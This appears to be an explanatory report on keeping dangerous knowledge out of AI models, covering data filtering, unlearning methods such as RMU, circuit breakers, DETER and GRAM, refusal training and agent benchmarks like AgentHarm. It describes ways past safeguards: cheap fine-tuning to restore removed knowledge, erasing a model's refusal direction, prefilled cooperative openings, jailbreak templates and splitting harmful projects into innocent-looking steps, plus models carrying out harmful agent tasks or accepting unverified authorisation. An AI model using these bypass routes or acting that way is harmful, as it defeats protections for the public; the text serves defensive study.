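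The gap between token and document filtering is more certain than the exact figure for either. The models spanned about two orders of magnitude in computing power, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so that estimate probably relies on extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model trained. It is also based on how well a model predicts text, and slightly worse prediction can correspond to a large factor in computing power.

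The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology. When they answered health questions in their own words, their answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Both forms of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, because unfiltered models learned much more medicine as they grew, while filtered models improved slowly. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn from the few examples that a filter misses. They want the trend tested beyond 7 billion parameters.

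Filtering became much less effective when the researchers flipped a small share of the classifier's labels at random. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by hiding far more text, up to half the corpus in some of their experiments, and training a larger model, which learns the permitted subjects from the remaining text. This works only if the developer can pay for the extra training, and the aggressive filters also lowered performance on the permitted subjects.

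### Hacking knowledge in a frontier-size model

The models in these experiments are far smaller than those that run current agents. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has published a comparison at a much larger scale, for hacking rather than biology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and from the simulated tasks used for its reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

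The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Independent testing also found that it was very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

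Moonshot's comparison may not be a fair test of training from scratch on filtered text. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the base may have learned from hacking text before Moonshot removed any. Moonshot's two versions also differ in their corpus and practice tasks, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either change.

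Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skill, and someone who understands how a program works already knows some of what they need to break it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has correctly classified as harmless. If they can, a filter that caught every harmful document would still leave a strong coding model able to attack software.

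### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the text that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, which amounted to two passes through the papers that WMDP's biology questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, stopped working after a small amount of the same training.

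Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore any of the filtered biology knowledge. This matters because businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents and could otherwise undo a safeguard by accident.

EleutherAI calls the result tamper-resistance rather than robustness because it expects filtering to fail if an attacker fine-tunes the model on enough good data. Computing power is no obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 if the attacker has a suitable dataset.

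O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone who can run 100 training steps can easily run thousands more. They expect data to be the bottleneck, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because it includes the cost of writing the tests, and the training papers came from PubMed, which is public. An attacker would mostly need to know which papers to collect. Truly dangerous instructions may be much harder to collect than published papers, but nobody has measured how much of that text an attacker would need.

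Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that uses further training to weaken a finished model's knowledge of a subject. They fine-tuned each of their largest models on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. Compared with RMU, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after removal. Removal, which hides the words from the model completely, therefore gave far more protection than loss masking, which only avoids training on them.

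Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering is equally durable in a different kind of model. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by filling in hidden ones. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. Developers typically release the models' weights. The team trained models of a widely used design, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins.

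Filtering again had more effect on larger models. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with it.

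However, most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. ESM-2 models predict most viral proteins poorly even without filtering, so there was little ability for a filter to remove. The same limit applied to Anthropic's experiment.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost entirely reversed the filter's effect. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The total cost rose with model size because larger models had more to recover, even though they learned faster at each step. The team had expected larger models to need less data. A much larger model might therefore be expensive to restore, although the cost would have to rise far above $80.

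Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger one. Differences in experimental setup may explain part of this disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share of that data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount.

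An attacker could also restore part of a filtered model's lost ability with harmless data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and it regained 63 percent of the performance it had lost on viral proteins. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had learned no biology from Wikipedia text, but these measurements were closely related to the missing subject. A safety test that fine-tunes only on unrelated text could miss such recovery.

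The costs for protein models leave out the work of finding the data, which is small because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, models trained without a viral family did not generalize to it from other families, and they recovered quickly once they were trained on its sequences. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on the models or the data.

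### When the agent can look it up

Fine-tuning takes some skill, but an agent with a browser can simply look up what the filter kept out of its training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Claude wrote each one from the abstract of a biology paper in WMDP's labelled set. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

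The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the abstract and knowledge from training. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when the abstract contained the answer, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

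Each question in the test came with exactly the right text, so retrieval was perfect. An agent on the open web has to think of a useful search, recognise a relevant page and notice when two sources conflict. Background knowledge helps with each task, so a filtered model may do worse on a real search than it did in the test. But an agent can search hundreds of times, and the models behind current agents read far better than a 6.9-billion-parameter model that was not trained to follow instructions.

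In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues reply that search attacks may not matter much, because the user could also find any text that a search tool can find, so the model adds little. This is a fair reading of their experiment. They had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial given the abstract, so a person with the abstract would not have needed the model. For the same reason, the test cannot show how much a model would help with material that the user does not understand.

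The reply applies better to a chatbot that looks up a fact than to an agent. An agent can read many papers that a novice might find just as easily but could not follow, combine them into a plan, and suggest what to try when a step fails. How much a filtered model helps therefore depends on how well it reasons about a subject it has seen only in its context, which the open-book test hardly measures.

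The evidence from medicine is mixed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models used medical words when the prompt contained them, but almost always wrongly, which suggests that a page of text cannot replace years of a subject's literature. Those models were small, and Rathi and Radford expect that a more capable model might learn from a few examples returned by a search tool. They add that such a model would have to do much of its thinking about the subject in writing, which would give classifiers more text to examine. This helps only if the model does write out its reasoning and the provider can read it, which the provider cannot do when a copy runs on someone else's computer.

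Filtering training data is likely to keep most of its value for knowledge that is hard to find, even when the agent has a browser. Some dangerous material is in obscure documents, or in scattered fragments that only look important to someone who already knows the field. A model trained on the whole corpus might have absorbed this material, but a search would probably miss it.

O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in the open-book result. A provider could train a model on filtered text and keep the dangerous reference material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher would get useful answers, while an anonymous customer would get a model with little knowledge of the subject. This works only if the provider controls what enters the model's context. If the anonymous customer's agent can also search the web, the provider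 has to restrict those searches too, or the agent can find whatever material in the database is also public. The idea fails for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model chooses what it reads.

Rathi and Radford propose keeping two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a full one for trusted users. The developer could make the full model by giving the filtered one a fairly modest amount of further training on the missing subject, rather than training from scratch. They expect this to remain expensive for an attacker. Since the protein models recovered for less than $80, much of the developer's advantage would have to come from already having the removed text, sorted and labelled. O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues both chose not to release the text they removed.

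## Erasing or isolating knowledge inside the model

Filtering only works before pretraining. If a model has already learned a dangerous subject, its developer can try to weaken that knowledge through unlearning. Two newer methods work during pretraining. The developer can train the model against the subject while it learns everything else, or steer knowledge of the subject into a part of the network that can be deleted later.

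An attacker can undo any of these methods with enough fine-tuning, just as they can undo filtering. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that the realistic goal for an open-weight model is to make the fine-tuning burdensome. Each method should be judged by how much text and effort an attacker needs to reverse it.

### RMU: scrambling one subject

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, corrupts the activations for text about one subject and is designed to leave them unchanged for everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP test.

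The method needs a "forget" set of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary text. It also needs a target, which is a random direction *u* multiplied by a large number *c*. Both stay fixed throughout. If *h* stands for the original model's activations at a chosen layer and *h′* for those of the model in training, RMU adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*h′* − *c·u*‖² on the forget set + *α* · ‖*h′* − *h*‖² on the retain set.

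The forget term pulls the activations for every dangerous document towards the same large, meaningless vector. The retain term penalises any change on ordinary text, and *α* sets the balance between the two. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers stay the same, but they process such large activations poorly.

On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. The score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Older unlearning methods lowered the biology score less and the MMLU score more. SCRUB, for example, left the biology score at 43.8 percent and cut MMLU to 51.2.

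The overall exam score dropped only slightly, but losses were larger in some subjects. RMU also removed introductory virology and computer security, which many students and system administrators need. A retain set of text close to the dangerous subject would protect related harmless knowledge, but it also retaught the model some of what RMU was removing, so the researchers used Wikipedia articles instead. They did not try unlearning chemistry because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the lost ability.

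Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beats it on two models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. Those scores come from models that no one has tampered with, so they can't show how long the unlearning would last if someone did.

### Circuit breaking: turning harmful processing aside

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea to stop harmful answers rather than erase a subject. They trained on harmful responses instead of scientific papers. For models that already refuse harmful requests, they deleted the request and kept the response, because the request might trigger a refusal and the harmful processing would never start.

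Circuit breaking has no random target. It makes the new activations orthogonal to the original ones, meaning at right angles to them, by minimising a weighted sum of

max(0, cos(*h′*, *h*)) on harmful text and ‖*h′* − *h*‖ on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Once it reaches 0, the first term stops changing the model. Training begins with all the weight on that term and ends with both terms weighted equally. The developer no longer has to find a good value for *c*, which takes extensive tuning in RMU.

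In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method cut the average success rate of hostile prompts across a range of attacks from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no change in general ability. The success rate of one attack, which supplies the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. Zou and colleagues also report considerably fewer harmful actions by agents under attack. Because the method targets the processing behind a harmful output, it does not depend on anticipating the wording of the prompt.

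These attacks leave the weights unchanged, and circuit breaking does much worse when someone can alter them. When O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles, the protection against biology questions quickly stopped working. Circuit breaking was more useful when combined with filtering. Filtered models still improved on the biology test when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, and adding circuit breaking largely prevented that improvement.

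### Why a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge

RMU and circuit breaking change how a network processes a subject, but they can meet their training objectives without removing the facts from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' 2023 argument that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. An attacker then has to train the model to bypass the wrapper, which takes far less text than teaching it virology. RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, so they can probably process the subject as before once the earlier layers produce usable activations again.

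Testing for hidden knowledge before release may miss it. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from an unlearned model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. But a probe examines only the model's current activations, and fine-tuning changes them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that a model can do terribly on a subject and still be easy to restore. They filtered medicine out of the training text for a model with about a billion parameters, then applied RMU to the finished model. Before fine-tuning it to restore the knowledge, they measured its loss on medical papers, a score that rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next words. Filtering alone left the loss 0.21 above that of an unfiltered model, and adding RMU raised the gap to 4.05. Yet closing the larger gap took only about one and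 a half times as much fine-tuning text as closing the smaller one.

### DETER: training against a subject during pretraining

DETER intervenes earlier. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and began with document filtering. They used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20 percent of the text. This caught 99 percent of the medical pages in their test sample, but more than half of the pages removed were not medical.

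They then used the most clearly medical of the removed pages, equal to 5 percent of the original corpus, as examples of what the model should fail to predict. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one suppression step on these pages. In simplified form, with *θ* for the weights and *η* for the step size, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* · ∇loss(permitted text)

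suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *c·η* · ∇loss(medical text).

∇loss is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. An ordinary step moves against the gradient and improves the model's predictions. Suppression uses gradient ascent, moving along the gradient instead, which makes the model worse at predicting the medical text. The multiplier *c* was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

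To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens of text this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
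| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER raised the amount of text needed for recovery about twentyfold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. The timing of unlearning seems to matter more than the objective. After gradient ascent on a finished 521-million-parameter model, recovery took only 1.06 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps between unlearning steps can repair unintended damage, and Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two kinds of step complement each other.

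The largest DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model. Its loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with increases of 0.44 after filtering alone and about 1 after token filtering or RMU. Suppression added roughly 2 percent to the computation needed for training, but it used a third to a half more memory because the training software kept a separate record of past updates for the suppression steps. The extra memory was worthwhile because, when a small model was trained with a shared record instead, its loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 rather than 0.57, with no gain in durability.

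Classifier errors do more harm under DETER than under filtering. A filter that removes a harmless page by mistake only keeps the model from learning from it, whereas DETER trains the model against the contents of any harmless page mistakenly placed in the suppression set. Glarou and Jaggi therefore set a much stricter threshold for suppression, at which 94 percent of the selected pages in their test sample were medical.

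Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used for pretraining, or 51 steps of fine-tuning at the attackers' 40,960 tokens per step. After filtering alone, two or three steps were enough. When the researchers continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, the DETER model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. These results come from one pretraining run per model and one benign subject.

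### Comparing 0.10 million tokens with 300 million

Recovery after two or three steps of fine-tuning seems to contradict the evidence that filtering is durable, but the experiments differed in almost every respect. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as much text, and the models never caught up with the unfiltered one.

| | Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | O'Brien and colleagues |
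|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text | 0.10 million tokens | 305 million tokens |
| Result | Matched the unfiltered model | Still below the unfiltered model when the attack ended |
| Yardstick | Loss on medical papers | Answers to WMDP biology questions |
| Subject removed | Human medicine | Biology related to weapons |
| Model | 1.03 billion parameters, about 20 billion training tokens | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion training tokens |
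| Filter | A classifier, removing 20% of the text | A keyword list, with or without a classifier, removing up to 8.4% of pretraining documents |
| Attack settings | Tuned to restore each model fastest | One fixed learning rate |

Much of the gap probably comes from using loss as the measure. Loss is an average over every word in a paper, including stock phrases, statistics and references, so a model can lower it by learning how medical papers are written without learning what any drug does. The filtered model also started only 0.21 above its target.

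Glarou and Jaggi also tested models of up to 521 million parameters on medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the largest of these filtered models had a loss on the correct answers 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When fine-tuning had brought it level with the unfiltered model on papers, the difference was 1.54, so by this test it had recovered no knowledge. For the corresponding DETER model, the difference fell from 5.33 to 2.32, which was still far from recovery.

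Differences in attack strength may explain part of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest, and they cite earlier work in which stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability that other researchers had reported. O'Brien and colleagues' models might have recovered sooner under a better-tuned attack. The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from attack strength and how much from subject, model size and filter.

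Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking did. Glarou and Jaggi found that DETER multiplied the durability of filtering by about 20, and RMU by about 1.5. These two results can't be combined to predict that DETER could withstand 6 billion tokens. Testing that would require a DETER model trained without weapons-related biology, a much longer attack, and a knowledge test at the end.

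How methods compare can also depend on the setup. Rathi and Radford found that hiding medical tokens was 13 times as durable as RMU, but in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models it was about 1.5 times as durable, possibly because they applied RMU to models whose training had already left out most medical text.

### GRAM: a removable module for each topic

Filtering, unlearning and DETER each produce a model with one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge, so a provider that wants different gaps for different users needs several models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting many such models from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

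Normally, any piece of training text can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing uses a label on the text to decide which weights may change. GRAM applies it as follows:

1. The developer sorts the training text into general text and a separate collection for each dual-use topic. The main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.
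2. Each layer of the network gets a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for every topic. In the main experiment, a module was a tenth as wide as the general block beside it.
3. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and its virology module to make predictions. The module learns from the result, while the general weights are frozen.
4. On general text, the general weights learn as usual. Some of the time the software also switches on a random module, so that general performance does not come to depend on whether a module is present.
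5. After training, the developer deletes a module to remove its topic, or keeps it for users who need that topic. Before an open-weight release, deletion is the only safe choice, since anyone with the weights could switch a module back on.

In a formula, the output of the expanded part of a layer is

general(*h*) + *m*₁ · virology(*h*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*h*) + …,

where *h* is the input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

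Step 3 is a simplification. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during training on dual-use text, but in the main experiment the researchers froze them on only about half of the dual-use batches. Letting these weights learn from the rest makes the model better at the topic but also lets more knowledge of it spread outside its module.

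Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a given kind of text by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that text equally well. A model with a ratio of 0.5 does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. On children's stories sorted by theme, GRAM scored 0.95 on themes it kept and 0.77 on themes it removed. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.78. The scores for removed themes are high because stories on different themes share most of their language.

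With the four real topics and models of 800 million parameters, GRAM again came close to filtering. The researchers compared five configurations, which required five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. They then fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed topic. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was light, using about 1/600 as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used.

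A simpler method that did nearly as well as GRAM is to train a model without the dual-use text, then add a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each topic. GRAM did better when several topics were switched on at once. Switching on all four of its modules left virology performance unchanged, whereas the adapters interfered with one another.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the model still learned the forbidden topics. It reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the virology in that text. However, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier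 tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in an unfamiliar language or style. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for further research.

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed topics. However, larger models still did better on those topics than smaller ones, so deleting a module does not guarantee a fixed level of ignorance. Each result from 2 billion parameters up comes from a single run.

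*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach but divides the knowledge more finely. It aims to make individual sources, such as one newspaper's articles, removable without further training. This is better suited to meeting a publisher's removal request than to removing dangerous knowledge spread across thousands of papers.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production Claude model and says it may never do so. Nobody on the project has tested it at frontier scale, and it is unclear whether the separation would persist after post-training. The evaluations measured only how well the models predicted text, and the medical questions in the DETER experiments show that this can be a poor guide to what a model knows.

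Like filtering, GRAM has difficulty separating out knowledge that is entangled with general ability. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code was used to train the general weights. Deleting the module might therefore leave much of the model's hacking skill in place.

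## Training the model to refuse harmful tasks

A developer who leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can still train the model not to use that knowledge for harmful requests. Refusal training also covers tasks that need no special knowledge, such as harassing someone by email. Unlike a filter on training data, it lets the same model help a nurse treat an overdose but refuse to help someone plan one.

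### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to predict good responses to many requests, including polite refusals of harmful ones. People or another model write these responses. The model learns the form of a refusal well from these examples, but they can't cover every request, and they don't show which other responses would have been worse.

Preference training adds that comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, people compare two responses to the same request. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score *r* so that

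probability that people prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse such requests. If they also prefer a refusal to a frank medical answer, it learns that too.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the reward model. For each pair of responses, it minimises

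−log σ( *β* · [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this training, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely.

Comparing responses by hand is slow and requires people to read a lot of disturbing text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (December 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with a list of written principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of responses, and its choices replaced human ones in reinforcement learning. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

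OpenAI's deliberative alignment (December 2024) teaches the model the text of its safety policies as well. OpenAI gave a reasoning model the policies together with a request, and had it work out which policy applied before answering. OpenAI then kept the best examples, removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it had to recall the policies unaided. Next, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that could read the policies. OpenAI reported fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals.

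Developers now combine these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes hired workers who compare responses and attack the models, and post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution. That constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long account of how the model should behave. OpenAI trains its models for "safe completions", which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. Training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within policy, which may be a general explanation without the dangerous details. The model therefore doesn't have to choose between full help and refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats safe completions in agentic tasks separately from those in conversation.

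### The ability stays

Refusal training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found one direction in each model's internal activity that was strong when the model refused. When the researchers erased that direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their general ability.

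Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. A model that begins with an apology goes on to refuse, but if an attacker supplies a cooperative opening, the model often continues much as it would have before the training. This probably explains why that attack worked so well in Zou and colleagues' tests before they added circuit breaking.

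Developers make versions of their models that don't refuse, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", to measure what the models can do. Anthropic gave the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 a simulated set of social media platforms and told it to run a campaign of several weeks to depress turnout for a candidate, or to inflame divisions between groups. To test whether the model would adapt, Anthropic had the software ban some of its accounts and limit its posting. The model scored within the range for the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test may be too easy.

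Refusals can also disappear between model versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several variants of an OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One early variant ran without the external classifiers, so only its own training could make it refuse. It rarely refused requests for help with evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders), although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6, and the updated variant refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have had some protection even if nobody had noticed the gap, but a copy of the early variant without the classifiers would have had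 almost none on this task.

### Why a refusal in conversation may not carry over to action

A typical refusal example pairs an openly harmful message with a polite "no". An agent often makes decisions after pages of search results and command output, and it acts by writing a tool call. This difference may partly explain why the models that Gupta and colleagues tested made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat.

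The wording of a task often gives no sign of harm. "Delete the old backups" is a routine command if newer copies exist, but otherwise it would erase the only backups. To refuse at the right moment, the model has to predict the consequences of the command, which may depend on facts that aren't in its context. Permission is just as hard to judge from text. Testing a company's website for weaknesses is normal work, but it is a crime without the owner's consent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify.

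A user can also divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. Someone planning an invoice fraud might ask the office assistant who approves payments at a supplier, then ask for a polite reminder in the finance director's usual style, then for a template that matches last year's invoices. An honest employee might ask for any of these. In the 2025 cyberattacks that Anthropic reported, the attackers similarly gave Claude small technical tasks without the full context and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Training on more of the usual refusal examples would not help much, because the model should answer each of these requests when it is made on its own.

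### AgentHarm

In October 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published AgentHarm, one of the first large tests of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, not just discuss them. It has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations in wording, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and then arrange delivery. The tools are simulated, so the agent doesn't send real messages or buy anything.

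Each task needs several tool calls in a sensible order. A grading program checks whether the agent made the right calls with the right details, and a language model judges narrower points, such as whether a message would be persuasive. The harm score therefore measures how competently the agent completes the task, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. The benchmark also includes harmless versions of the tasks, which measure how capable the agent is when it has no reason to refuse.

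Many 2024 models carried out harmful tasks without being jailbroken. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 percent of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2 percent. GPT-4o refused about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2 percent, but a single jailbreak template, adapted from one for chatbots, cut its refusal rate to 16.7 percent and raised its harm score from 13.5 to 68.7 percent. The jailbroken models still planned and used tools competently, which is consistent with evidence that refusal training does not remove a model's ability to do harmful tasks.

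AgentHarm states its harmful goals openly, so it doesn't test whether a model notices a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. A high refusal rate on it is best treated as a minimum requirement.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic now reports two tests of this kind for each major model. The Claude Code test uses 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software that secretly monitors someone, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as requests to analyse the output of a security test. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times. The test for agents that operate a computer uses 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The table gives the results from the September card. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

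| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests as a coding agent and the most as a computer-use agent. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model. The tests are also small, so the 6.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on malicious coding requests amounts to about four of 61 prompts.

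Two models that each refuse 90 percent of harmful prompts on average can differ in how well they resist a persistent attacker. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of refusing each attempt, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. If it always refused the same 90 percent of prompts and always complied with the other 10 percent, repeating a refused prompt would never work, but anyone whose request resembled one of the other 10 percent would succeed on the first try.

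Counting refusals can also miss partial help. In a conversation about elections, a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but in doing so it described how someone could construct such a list. Anthropic notes that the description could make the task easier.

Newer models don't necessarily refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with permitted security work most often. Anthropic has since released another model, again in two versions with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

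OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, again treats agentic safe completions as a separate subject. This makes direct comparison with Anthropic's tests difficult, because those tests count refusals, while a test of safe completions can count a partial, harmless answer as a success.

### Training each step of a search

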